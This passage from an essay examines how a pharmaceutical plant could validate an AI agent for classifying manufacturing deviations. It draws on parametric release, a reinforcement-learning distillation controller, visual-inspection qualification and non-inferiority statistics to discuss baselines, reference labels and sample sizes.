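Real-time testing can be better than the laboratory test because it usually produces far more data. In the earlier example of a batch with one defective tablet in a thousand, a random sample of 100 contained no defective tablet about nine times in ten. If instruments on the line measured 10,000 tablets at random, the chance of missing every defective one would be about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045). That assumes the instruments detect a defect when they measure one, which the parallel testing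 has to establish.

The Qualified Person still decides whether to release each batch, based on the real-time results, any other required tests and compliance with GMP. Real-time testing is therefore a precedent for replacing a test, but not for automating the release decision.

### Sterilisation without a sterility test

Parametric release is the oldest form of real-time release. Under it, a company sterilises a product in its final sealed container and releases it based on the record of the sterilisation cycle, without testing samples for microbes. FDA's *Parametric Release of Parenteral Drug Products Terminally Sterilized by Moist Heat* (2012) dates the agency's first approvals to 1985, for certain injectable medicines in large containers.

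Regulators could give up the sterility test because it is weak. Suppose that 1% of the containers in a batch are contaminated and a laboratory tests 20 of them. It will miss all the contaminated containers about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Even if it picks one, the culture medium supports the growth of only some microbes. Sadowski and Langille likewise consider the test severely limited as a statistical basis for sterility, though one of them works at Baxter Healthcare, which has an interest in the subject.

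The machine plays a small part in the decision. Instruments record temperature, pressure and time, and at least two independent systems must check the record against the specification. The European Commission accepts either two people or a validated computer plus a person for this check.

EU rules allow parametric release only after sterilisation by moist heat, dry heat or radiation, and FDA's policy covers moist heat alone. If any critical parameter fails, FDA expects the company to reject the load and investigate, even if the load passes a sterility test. Losing the indicator that monitors the load also counts as a failure. An AI agent would need an equivalent rule, because a language model can produce a confident classification from a record with a page missing.

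Beforehand, the company must show that its sterilization cycle leaves at most one container in a million non-sterile. EMA asks for studies of how heat spreads through the load, with at least three runs for each loading pattern. FDA asks that temperature measurements taken directly in the load be accurate to within 0.5°C, and notes that an error of that size changes the calculated killing effect by about 10%.

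A person still judges the cases that fixed limits do not settle. FDA distinguishes critical parameters, such as the time at sterilising temperature, from key parameters, such as the time the chamber takes to heat up. The company must reject a load that fails a critical parameter. If a key parameter is out of range, the company must document its justification for whatever it does with the load. Deciding what to do in that second case closely resembles our agent's task, and FDA's policy still called for a reasoned justification after more than 25 years of parametric release.

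### A learned controller at a Japanese chemical plant

In the three examples involving medicines, people can state in advance what the machine will do with a given reading. Engineers at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went further and let a controller work out its own way of operating a distillation column. Yokogawa, an automation company, supplied the controller, and the column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR until ENEOS Materials took over JSR's rubber business in April 2022.

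The controller sets two valves. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones produce the most reward. The engineers rewarded it for keeping the liquid level in the column steady and for using as much waste heat as possible, two aims that can conflict. Operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional automatic control could not cope with sudden changes in the weather.

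The AI controller at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant first learned on a simulator. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then tested it on past operating data and on live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. It controlled the valves directly only after that. Sakura said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier": rule-based limits restricted its settings, the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

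In the main trial, the controller ran the column without a break for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported that all the product met its standards and that people had to do little more than monitor. But in Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

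The controller moves valves without a person approving each movement. The companies formally adopted it in March 2023, after almost a year of operation through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam and carbon dioxide than under manual control. A footnote limits the comparison to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not describe the whole plant. According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems.

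This is good evidence that a learned controller can work in routine production, but all of it comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The accounts also differ on whether the model changed after a shutdown, which would matter in a validated medicines process. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. According to its customer story, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the model that ran stably for a year was a revised version of the one used in the 35-day trial.

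### How far language-model agents have come

The Yokkaichi controller outputs two valve settings for one column and does not use a language model. Its deployment is publicly documented, with a named plant, a defined task, dates, results and continued use after the trial. By autumn 2026 there seemed to be no comparable public account of a language-model agent making quality decisions in a medicines factory.

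Purolea's use of AI agents for GMP work is probably the best documented. It was more than a pilot, since the firm sold the products concerned, but it provides little evidence of what a well-tested agent could do.

Most other published material, such as Langer and Vuolo's article and ISPE's comments on the European draft, is about what such systems might do. Companies may be running unpublished pilots. Even a long list of factories "using agents" would not show how many let an agent's decision take effect before a person approved it, because, as Drapeau pointed out, one label can cover very different systems.

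### Does the comparison hold for a deviation agent?

The precedents show that a machine can act without case-by-case approval even when nobody can write out its steps beforehand, and the lack of such steps is one objection to agents. Nobody wrote out the Yokkaichi controller's valve movements in advance, and some of them surprised experienced operators. The plant could tolerate this because it could measure the movements' results and keep them within limits.

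The first difficulty for a deviation agent is that no instrument measures how serious a deviation is. The older systems act on temperatures, liquid levels and drug content. Some of these values are estimates from a model, as with the near-infrared probe, but a laboratory can check the probe's estimate by analysing the same powder. For a deviation, the plant can ask several experts to agree on the correct class, but under WHO's scheme another company could justify a different one.

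The agent also faces a much wider range of cases. Q13 describes a feeder surge with two numbers, its size and its duration, so a program can easily tell when a surge is larger than any the developers studied. The agent instead receives deviations as text, which can be about any machine, material or person in the plant. A deviation may be worded like a hundred earlier cases but differ from all of them in an important detail.

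Feedback on classification errors is also slow, and sometimes never arrives. If operators adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, the 35-day trial covered about 3,360 intervals, and a bad setting would soon have shown up in the liquid level. The invented plant would need more than two years to collect that many deviations, and only about 67 of them would be critical. A wrong classification may come to light only when the fault recurs or a patient complains. An event wrongly classed as minor also gets no root-cause investigation, which is where the mistake would most likely have been found.

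Parametric release shows that fast feedback isn't always necessary. A company that uses it would rarely find out about one non-sterile container in a million, but can manage without that feedback because it knows how heat kills microbes and can calculate the effect of a given cycle. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an agent reads a deviation report and classifies the deviation correctly.

The comparison works better for some of the agent's four tasks than for others. If the agent routes a record to the wrong desk, the person who receives it will probably notice within a day and send it on. If it opens a CAPA without good reason, the colleagues who get the tasks can see the CAPA and cancel it. As with a wrong valve setting, someone soon sees these errors and can reverse them. But when the agent leaves a relevant case out of its search results, nothing on the screen shows that the case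 is missing. Misclassification is also hard to notice, at least when the agent wrongly chooses "minor".

The plant could, however, make part of the classification task more like the tasks the older systems handle. For the dryer whose air ran too hot for twenty minutes, engineers could test during development how far above the limit the temperature can go, and for how long, before the tablets change. A short program, without a language model, could then class any excursion within those bounds as minor and count how often they occurred. It would have a measured variable, a known range and a laboratory method to check it against. The plant might still want an agent for deviations for which nobody can set such bounds, such as a sterility test by inadequately trained staff.

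## How good is the practice an agent would replace?

People who classify deviations sometimes choose the wrong class, and an agent that replaces them will too. In clause 4.3 of the draft European annex on AI, headed "No decrease", PIC/S proposes as a condition of use that a model's acceptance criteria be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The company should therefore know how well that process performs. The draft would keep a language model out of critical work even if it met this condition, but the condition is reasonable for any kind of agent.

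Measuring current performance is the hard part. The hypothetical plant can count its 1,500 deviations a year from its database. To count how many its staff misclassified, someone has to determine the correct class for each one, and the plant normally has no reason to do that once a case is closed.

A single accuracy figure would also mislead. Only 30 of the 1,500 deviations are critical, so an agent that called every deviation non-critical would be right 98% of the time. The draft lists metrics that measure different kinds of error separately, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model identifies) and specificity (the share of other cases that it correctly rules out). It also lets a company set different criteria for different subgroups, such as defects of different severity.

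### Four baselines

Suppose the invented plant tests its agent on serious deviations, those in the major or critical class, and the agent recognises 92% of them (all figures here are invented). Whether that is good enough depends on the baseline, which is the measured performance of the practice the agent would replace. The plant could choose from at least four baselines.

| Baseline | Serious deviations recognised | Does an agent at 92% match it? |
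|---|---|---|
| The site's average | 88% | Yes |
| The site's staff, assisted by search software | 93% | No |
| The site's best staff | 95% | No |
| The best documented practice in the industry | 97% | No |

Clause 4.3 is most naturally read as meaning the site's average, because on most days the agent would replace an average investigator. But that standard only ensures that investigations get no worse, so a plant with careless investigators could meet it with a careless agent.

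Comparing the agent with the best staff sets a higher standard, but the best score may reflect luck rather than skill. Suppose ten equally good investigators, each with a true accuracy of 88%, classified 25 serious cases apiece. The chance that at least one of them got 24 or more right would be about 86%. The plant would then hold its agent to 96%, which none of its investigators could sustain.

The best documented practice in the industry is in principle the most attractive baseline, but it is probably the hardest to use. Companies define and classify deviations differently, so a 97% rate elsewhere may reflect clearer definitions or easier cases.

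The remaining comparison, with staff who already use software, seems the fairest one for deciding whether to remove the human approver. Part of an agent's advantage may come from its search of old records, and a person could use the same search. If the plant compares its agent with unaided investigators, it credits the agent with a benefit that doesn't depend on letting it act alone. Clause 4.3 does not rule this out, and even gives a plant a reason not to buy its investigators a search tool first, because the tool would raise the standard the agent has to meet.

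The clause also refers to a process, which may involve more than one person. If an investigator recognises 85% of serious deviations and a quality reviewer catches half of those the investigator missed, together they recognise 92.5%. An agent that recognises 90% would do better than the investigator alone but worse than the two together. A plant that measured only its investigators could therefore install the agent, drop the reviewer's check and miss more serious deviations than before.

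### How manufacturers measure their inspectors

Makers of injectable medicines have measured human performance for decades because they must inspect every filled container for particles, cracks and other defects. In the standard manual method, an inspector looks at each container without magnification for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) reports that a third of FDA's recall notices for sterile injectables between 2017 and 2021 were due to visible particles and related concerns. It also notes that Annex 1, the EU guideline on sterile products, already requires automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection. The "No decrease" clause extends this requirement to AI.

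The usual way to show this is a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. It starts from the fact that inspection is probabilistic, so the same person may reject a container in the morning and pass it in the afternoon. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma applied the method at its site in Vernouillet, France:

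1. The site assembled a test kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle and 90% were good. The particles were of glass, steel, plastic, fibre and piston seal, in several sizes.
2. Five qualified inspectors each inspected the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 results for every container.
3. The share of the 50 inspections in which people rejected a container became its probability of detection.
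4. Containers that people rejected at least 70% of the time formed the reject zone. Those below 30% formed the acceptance zone, and the rest the grey zone.
5. The site averaged the human detection rates over the reject zone. The machine then inspected the kit 50 times, and its average over the same containers had to be at least as high.

A small invented example shows what this criterion counts.

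| Container | People reject it | Machine rejects it | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 60% | Reject |
| B | 90% | 100% | Reject |
| C | 96% | 100% | Reject |
| D | 40% | 100% | Grey |

People average 86% over the three containers in the reject zone and the machine averages 86.7%, so the machine passes. It finds the particle in container A less often than people do, but its gains on B and C more than make up for this. Container D isn't counted in the average, so the machine would have passed even if it had missed D every time.

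Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025) limit this trading of one container against another in their good-practice guide, *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*. They want the machine to match people within each defined category of defect, but don't require it to match them on each container. A deviation agent would need a similar limit, because a plant should not accept more missed critical deviations in exchange for fewer errors on trivial ones.

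The industry's guide also sets a baseline for the machine, which has to do at least as well as the average of a site's qualified inspectors working without magnification. That average includes only inspectors who have found every critical defect in a test kit and kept wrongful rejections below a set limit, for example 5–10%.

Test conditions may make people look better than they are in routine work. Some regulatory inspectors expect companies to test staff at the end of a shift, when they are tired. Posset and colleagues doubt that an examination can reproduce fatigue, because nervousness releases adrenalin, which counteracts it. They rely on breaks instead, aiming for 30 minutes' inspection followed by at least five minutes' rest, for no more than four hours in total. If performance still drops in routine work, a machine held to these test results has to match people at their best, which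 errs on the side of safety. Investigators will probably also read a file more carefully when they know that someone is scoring their classifications.

A machine can also reject a defective container for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product contains harmless air bubbles, so the site checked stored images to make sure that the machine had rejected containers because of the particle rather than a bubble. The first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences, which led the site to look for a statistical way to justify fewer than 50 passes.

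### What people and machines detect

People are much more likely to see large particles than small ones. Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine* reports figures from John Shabushnig, then a senior manager at Pfizer, for particles in a 10 ml vial of clear solution. The chance of detection is slightly above zero at 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), 40% at 100 and over 95% at 200. Gassenbauer gives about 4% for the 50-micrometre particle. He notes that a person with normal eyesight can make out a gap of that size on a printed chart from 18 cm away, so the difficulty is finding a small moving object in a liquid within seconds.

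At a 40% detection rate, a 100-micrometre particle falls in the grey zone. A machine that missed every such particle could still pass the Knapp test at a site whose inspectors perform as Shabushnig describes. The test therefore shows only that a machine is no worse than people at finding what people usually find.

*Monitoring of Visible Particles in Parenteral Products by Manual Visual Inspection* (2024) reports a blinded study at nine biopharmaceutical companies, whose inspectors examined several types and sizes of particle in small vials. Detection varied with the type and number of particles as well as their size, and the study found no single visibility limit that applied to all types. Even for this simple task, an industry-wide baseline would therefore have to specify the particle and the container.

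*Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) directly compared people with a machine, using 16 vials at a hospital in Lyon. Ten contained glass, stopper fragments or textile fibres, and six had no defects. Three technicians inspected each vial once by hand and once on a semi-automated device that spun the vial and magnified it twofold. An automated machine inspected each vial 30 times. It looked for objects that moved between successive images, apparently without deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from examples. The table gives the share of inspections that each method got wrong.

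| Contents of the vial | Technicians, both methods | Machine, 50 ml vials | Machine, 10 ml vials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, 600 micrometres or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Glass, 224 micrometres | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stopper fragments | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fibres (two vials of each size) | 0% | 43% and 70% | 83% and 90% |
| No defect (three vials of each size) | 0% | 0%, 17% and 50% | 0%, 53% and 73% |

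Overall, the machine detected the defect in 124 of 300 inspections of defective vials, or about 41%. The 28% in the study's abstract matches the result for the fibre vials alone. The machine rejected good vials in 32% of inspections. Jambon and colleagues suggest that the machine failed to detect whether the liquid was swirling properly, which the technicians could check by eye.

The technicians' perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. They had trained on the same collection of vials, and the glass particles were of sizes that people nearly always see. They also inspected defective vials only 30 times with each method, and someone who misses one defect in ten would still get a perfect score about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). The machine's poor result applies to one device at one hospital, but it shows why a plant should not assume that automation will match its staff.

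Other machines err in the opposite direction. According to the industry note *Automated Visual Inspection*, automated systems can recognise much smaller particles than people can, so they repeatedly reject containers that an employee had passed as good. They may also mistake air bubbles for particles. A manufacturer sees both as a high rate of false rejects, although the machine was right about the small particles.

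Deep learning might help with the bubbles, because a network can learn from examples how they differ from particles. Gassenbauer concludes from his review of the literature that deep learning can reduce inspection errors if a company manages its data and risks well. He also quotes the US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, as saying that early studies showed fewer false rejects and better detection. The Pharmacopeia chapter cites an online article and a conference presentation from 2019. These statements suggest an improvement, but without error rates for both kinds of machine on the same containers, a plant can't tell how large it would be compared with its own baseline.

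### Agreement between reviewers

These inspection studies do not show how often people misclassify deviations, name the wrong root cause or overlook errors in a batch record. The invented plant also cannot use their figures for work that depends on someone's assessment of risk, so it would have to measure its own staff's error rates.

The cheapest place to start is agreement. If two investigators classify the same deviation differently, at least one of them has departed from whatever the right answer is. Suppose two of the plant's reviewers independently classify 100 past deviations as minor or serious, with these invented results:

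| | Reviewer B: minor | Reviewer B: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: minor** | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| **Reviewer A: serious** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

They agree on 92 cases out of 100, but much of that agreement could be chance, because each calls 92% of cases minor. If they assigned the classes at random in those proportions, both would say "minor" 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64% of the time and "serious" 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time, so they would agree 85.28% of the time.

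Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The value of 0.46 is consistent with the table, where the reviewers agreed on only four of the 12 deviations that at least one of them called serious.

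Kappa depends on how often reviewers call cases serious, so two plants with different mixes of deviations cannot compare their values directly. If each reviewer had called half the cases serious, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Basic kappa also treats a disagreement between minor and critical as no worse than one between minor and major, though weighted versions can count it more heavily. Kappa can also be high when both reviewers are wrong, because they may share a misconception.

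In batch-record review, agreement between reviewers can be used to estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of records, another independently finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%, which suggests that the first reviewer's 20 errors are about 80% of the total and that the records contain about 25. Together the reviewers found 23 (20 + 15 − 12), so about two remain. This estimate is probably too low, because some errors are probably hard for every reviewer to see.

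### When the reference answer may be wrong

To score an agent, the plant needs reference answers, and the obvious source is its own database of classified deviations. Suppose 100 past deviations were truly serious and staff recognised 80 of them. An agent that reproduced every past classification would get a perfect score while missing 20 serious deviations, and one that recognised all 100 would appear to raise 20 false alarms. The same problem arises with the inspection machine that detects particles people miss.

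The database also cannot supply the baseline, because staff scored against their own past answers would be right 100% of the time by definition, and an agent could at best match them. "No decrease" is meaningful only if the reference answers come from a source other than the staff or the agent.

Even carefully prepared expert labels, used as the reference for judging inspectors, can be wrong. Das (2020), in *Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products*, works through an invented test in which three inspectors each examine 100 vials three times. Experts have already labelled 80 of the vials good and 20 bad. The inspectors agree with the experts in 862 of 900 inspections (95.8%), but disagree in eight of the nine inspections of one vial labelled good. Das advises the experts to inspect that vial again and preferably replace it with one that is more clearly good.

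Inspecting the vial again is sound advice, since the experts may have missed something. Replacing it is more doubtful, because leaving it out raises accuracy to 96.6% (861 of 891) without any improvement in inspection. Likewise, if a plant removed every disputed deviation from its test, its staff and its agent would both score higher, but the plant would learn nothing about the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

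PIC/S wants companies to verify test data labels by a process that ensures a very high degree of correctness, and mentions independent verification by several experts, validated equipment and laboratory tests. It advises against using generative AI to produce the labels. When a label records how serious a deviation is, expert verification is usually the only one of these methods available.

A blinded panel is one way to use them. Each member would classify a deviation without seeing the original class, the agent's answer or the other members' opinions. With five members, the plant could adapt Knapp's zones. Deviations that four or five members call serious would form the equivalent of the reject zone, and those that split the panel three to two would form a grey zone, which the plant should report separately. The analogy is limited because an inspector can examine the same vial ten times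 without recognising it, whereas an expert will remember a deviation report. The panel also sees only what the original investigator wrote down. If that person never checked the dryer's earlier faults, all five experts may classify the deviation as "minor" because they don't know about those faults.

Later outcomes, such as a recurring fault or a patient's complaint, don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they are slow to appear, and good decisions can prevent them. If staff correctly call a deviation critical and the company rejects the batch, no patient is harmed, so no outcome confirms that the staff were right. Outcomes are more useful for judging whether staff found the root cause of a fault. If the plant replaces a worn seal and the dryer fault never returns, the seal was probably the cause, although the fault might have stopped for some other reason.

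The remaining option is to plant cases whose answers are known because someone designed them. Test kits for inspectors can work this way, but many companies fill them with production rejects, which contain only defects that somebody has already caught. To avoid this, van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel*, made their own defective vials at a hospital in Groningen. They chipped glass from pipettes, cut slivers from rubber stoppers and pulled fibres from cloths, and adjusted the results until experienced inspectors found them realistic. They numbered the vials in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Two qualified people then confirmed which vials had visible defects, so the answers still depended partly on human judgement.

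The invented plant could do the same with paperwork by changing weights or removing signatures in copies of old batch records and counting how many of the errors a reviewer finds. To test classification, it could write deviation reports in which an operator uses an expired active ingredient and only an attachment mentions the expiry date. Real operations produce 30 critical cases a year, but the plant could write as many as the test needs. The tests should run in a separate copy of the system, because invented deviations in genuine GMP records would be a data-integrity problem.

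Planted cases test only the mistakes their designer thought of, and they can change how people behave. Inspectors who meet too many defects start to expect them and reject more. Posset and colleagues note that test kits usually contain only about 10% defective units for this reason. A deviation test in which half the cases were critical would overstate how alert staff are when the true share is 2%.

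For the invented plant, planted cases seem the best way to measure how often staff miss critical deviations, and a blinded panel seems the best way to judge the ordinary ones. Later outcomes would provide a check on both methods. Staff and the agent should classify the same cases, and the panel should not know whether staff or the agent gave each answer. Staff should also have the search software they would use if the plant never let the agent act alone.

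## How much test evidence would show that an agent is at least as good?

Once the invented plant has cases with trustworthy answers, it has to decide how many to use. In a first test, its staff classify 30 critical deviations and recognise 27, while the agent classifies another 30 and recognises 24. (These and all test results below are invented.) A standard test shows no statistically significant difference between 90% and 80% with so few cases (p ≈ 0.28), and someone at the plant may conclude that the agent has matched the staff.

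Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the agent is at least as good as the staff. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that an ordinary test assumes two methods work equally well and rejects that assumption only if it would make the observed result very improbable. With 30 cases each, a 10-point gap isn't improbable. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from an agent 28 points worse than the staff to one 8 points better. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* says a study may miss a real difference because the sample is too small or because the study could not have revealed the difference anyway. If a company accepted "no significant difference" as proof, the easiest way to get that result would be to test as little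 as possible.

### Assuming that the agent is worse

Non-inferiority testing removes that incentive by reversing the starting assumption. Let S be the share of critical deviations that staff recognise and A the share that the agent recognises. M is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the baseline that the plant has fixed in advance as acceptable. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: S − A ≥ M, so the agent is unacceptably worse.
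- Alternative hypothesis: S − A < M, so any shortfall is smaller than the margin.

The plant assumes the null hypothesis is true until the data refute it. This method, non-inferiority testing, comes from clinical trials, where researchers often compare a new drug with an existing one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) is final guidance, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft. The European draft excludes quality assessments from its scope, so a factory can use it only by analogy.

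Under that draft, the result depends on where the 95% confidence interval for the difference A − S lies.

| Claim about the agent | What the interval must show |
|---|---|
| Superiority (it is better than staff) | The whole interval is above 0 |
| Non-inferiority (it is not unacceptably worse) | The whole interval is above −M |
| Equivalence (it is neither much worse nor much better) | The whole interval is between −M and +M |

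An agent whose true shortfall is exactly M will pass the non-inferiority test only 2.5% of the time. The right goal for the plant is non-inferiority rather than equivalence, because the plant has no reason to reject an agent for recognising too many critical deviations.

"Non-inferior" can be misleading. Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass* that a large trial may show a treatment to be both non-inferior and inferior. If the plant's margin is 5 points and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to −1, the agent passes, although the data show that it is worse than the staff. The plant can defend using the agent because it decided beforehand that it could accept such a loss, but it shouldn't tell an inspector that the agent is at least as good.

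### The margin

PIC/S, however, asks for acceptance criteria "at least as high" as the performance of the process that a model replaces. Read literally, that allows no shortfall, so M is zero and the plant has to show that the agent is better than the staff. An agent exactly as good as the staff would then pass 2.5% of the time, however many cases the plant used. Schumi and Wittes likewise point out that only an infinite sample could show exact equivalence. But an agent that truly recognised 95% of critical deviations, when staff recognised 90%, would have a 90% chance of passing a test with 578 cases each for the agent and the staff.

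On a looser reading, the agent's observed score only has to match or exceed the staff's. An agent that is just as good would then pass about half the time, but a worse one could also pass. With 100 cases each, an agent that truly recognises 85% would match or beat staff who recognise 90% about one time in six. PIC/S asks for enough test data to calculate the results "with adequate statistical confidence", but specifies no level of confidence and no margin. A plant whose agent is only as good as its staff therefore seems to need a margin, and should be ready to explain to inspectors why it has one.

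There is no general formula for the size of the margin. The European Medicines Agency's older guideline, which the 2025 draft is meant to replace, states that no rule can cover every clinical situation and requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds. The newer draft is useful mainly because it rules out certain arguments. Under that draft, a company should not set the margin to fit the size of trial it can run. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a loss that matters to patients, the company should admit that it can't demonstrate the claim to the expected standard. It also may not widen the margin because it expects the new treatment to have other advantages. At the plant, this rules out accepting more missed deviations on the grounds that the agent will be faster.

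If staff miss 10% of critical deviations, a five-point margin allows the agent to miss almost 15%, which is almost 50% more. Over 30 critical deviations a year, that is up to 4.5 misses instead of 3. A two-point margin allows up to 3.6. Whether either margin is acceptable depends on what happens after a miss, especially how often the batch record review catches it. The five-point margin would be hard to defend for errors that nobody is likely to catch later.

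Margins can also add up over successive tests. Schumi and Wittes describe "biocreep", in which drug B is non-inferior to drug A, and drug C to drug B, but C may be much less effective than A. Software changes more often than medicines do. If the first version of the agent falls almost 5 points short of the staff, and each of the next two falls almost 5 points short of the one before, detection drops from 90% to about 75%, even though every version passed its test. The plant can prevent this by comparing each new version with the original human baseline.

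### The number of cases

With a margin, the plant can calculate how many cases it needs. Suppose that staff and agent both truly recognise 90% of critical deviations, and that each classifies a separate group of cases. The number of cases per group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [2 × 0.9 × 0.1] / M²

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an unacceptable agent to 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives an agent as good as the staff a 90% chance of passing (the test's "power"). The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, adding 0.9 × 0.1 for the staff and the same for the agent. For a margin of 5 points (M = 0.05), n is about 757, and for 2 points it is 4,729. Both figures use the unrounded values of 1.96 and 1.28. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of cases.

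The test needs far fewer cases if staff and agent classify the same ones. Only discordant cases, which one gets right and the other gets wrong, help show which is better, and their share of all cases replaces the term in square brackets. If staff and agent made their mistakes independently, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases would be discordant. The plant would still need 757 cases, but it could use each one to test both. Usually some cases are hard for both, so the discordant share is lower. If it is 10%, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 421 cases.

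| Margin | Separate cases, both groups together | Same cases, 10% discordant | Years to collect the shared cases at 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 106 | 3.5 |
| 5 points | 1,514 | 421 | 14 |
| 2 points | 9,458 | 2,627 | 88 |

Suppose the plant manages to obtain 421 critical cases. Staff alone recognise 23 of them, the agent alone recognises 19, both recognise 356 and both miss 23. The agent therefore recognises 4 fewer cases than the staff, a difference of about 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 4 points worse than the staff to 2 points better, so the agent passes if the allowed margin is 5 points but fails if it is 2.

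These calculations assume a careful test. Carelessness usually helps the agent by hiding differences between it and the investigators. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial with random assignment so badly botched that each group receives an equal mixture of both treatments. The groups will look alike, and the trial will probably appear to show non-inferiority. The same problem would arise if the plant's staff could see the agent's answers before giving their own. Easy cases also hide differences. If every test report had "expired active ingredient" in its title, a poor agent and an excellent investigator would both score 100%. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference its "assay sensitivity", and warns that the result may be impossible to interpret when this is in doubt.

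The agency also advises checking whether the existing treatment performed as it had in earlier trials. If staff who normally recognise 90% of critical deviations recognise only 80% in the test, an agent that does as well as them has matched an unusually poor performance. The plant should find out why the staff did worse before it relies on the result.

### Tests without a single miss

For the worst errors, a plant may prefer an absolute limit to a comparison. It might require, for instance, that the agent miss no more than 1% of critical deviations, whatever the staff miss. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive what a test without any failures shows. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of getting n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The plant looks for the number of cases at which this chance falls to 5%:

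(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An agent has to get 299 cases right in a row to exclude a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to exclude one above 0.1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates the upper limit as 3/n after n cases without a miss, which gives 1% for 300 cases.

Manufacturers know this calculation well. Quality Digest calls it the success-run theorem and describes it as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing. A guest column in Pharmaceutical Online (2016) applies it to process validation, where at least 299 parts must pass without a failure to support the claim that a part is 99% reliable. A production line can make 299 parts quickly, but the invented plant, with 30 critical deviations a year, would need about ten years to collect 299 deviations and about a century to collect 2,995.

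Even a good agent is likely to fail this test. An agent that misses 0.5% of critical deviations, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 cases without a miss only about 22% of the time. The plant can allow one miss if it says so in advance, but it then needs 473 cases. An agent that only matches staff who miss 10% would almost certainly fail either version. A 1% limit is therefore much stricter than current practice, and the plant should have a reason for it, such as an error that no later check would catch.

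Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless because nobody has seen it do harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds the question of how thoroughly the investigators looked. If the plant's reference answers are wrong for some critical deviations, the agent may miss those deviations without anyone recording an error.

### Where could the cases come from?

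Plants could get more critical deviations by pooling them. Ten plants with 30 a year each would have 300 in a year. They would first have to agree on definitions, and their cases would not be fully independent. If the agent handles one plant's style of writing reports poorly, it will tend to fail repeatedly there. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per plant and ρ measures how much more alike results are within a plant than between plants. With 30 cases per plant and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 2.45, so the 300 cases provide about as much evidence as 122 independent ones. If the agent missed none of them, the test would rule out only miss rates above about 2.4%.

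Testing the agent on old cases avoids waiting for new ones, but the plant's records don't reliably show which ones were critical. Suppose that 300 of the plant's last 15,000 deviations were critical and that staff missed one in ten of them. The database would then list 270 as critical, and the other 30 would be among the 14,730 listed as less serious. A panel that reread those at random would find about one missed critical case for every 490 it read. If the plant tests only on the 270, it leaves out the critical cases that its staff found hardest to recognize.

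Planted cases solve the shortage of critical deviations, because the plant's staff could write 299 in a few months. But these are less likely than real deviations to be independent. If staff write them by varying ten basic stories, an agent that understands the ten will get all 299 right, and the 1% limit will apply only to further variations on those stories. Generative AI would write the cases faster, but PIC/S discourages this, as it does for labels, and expects a full justification.

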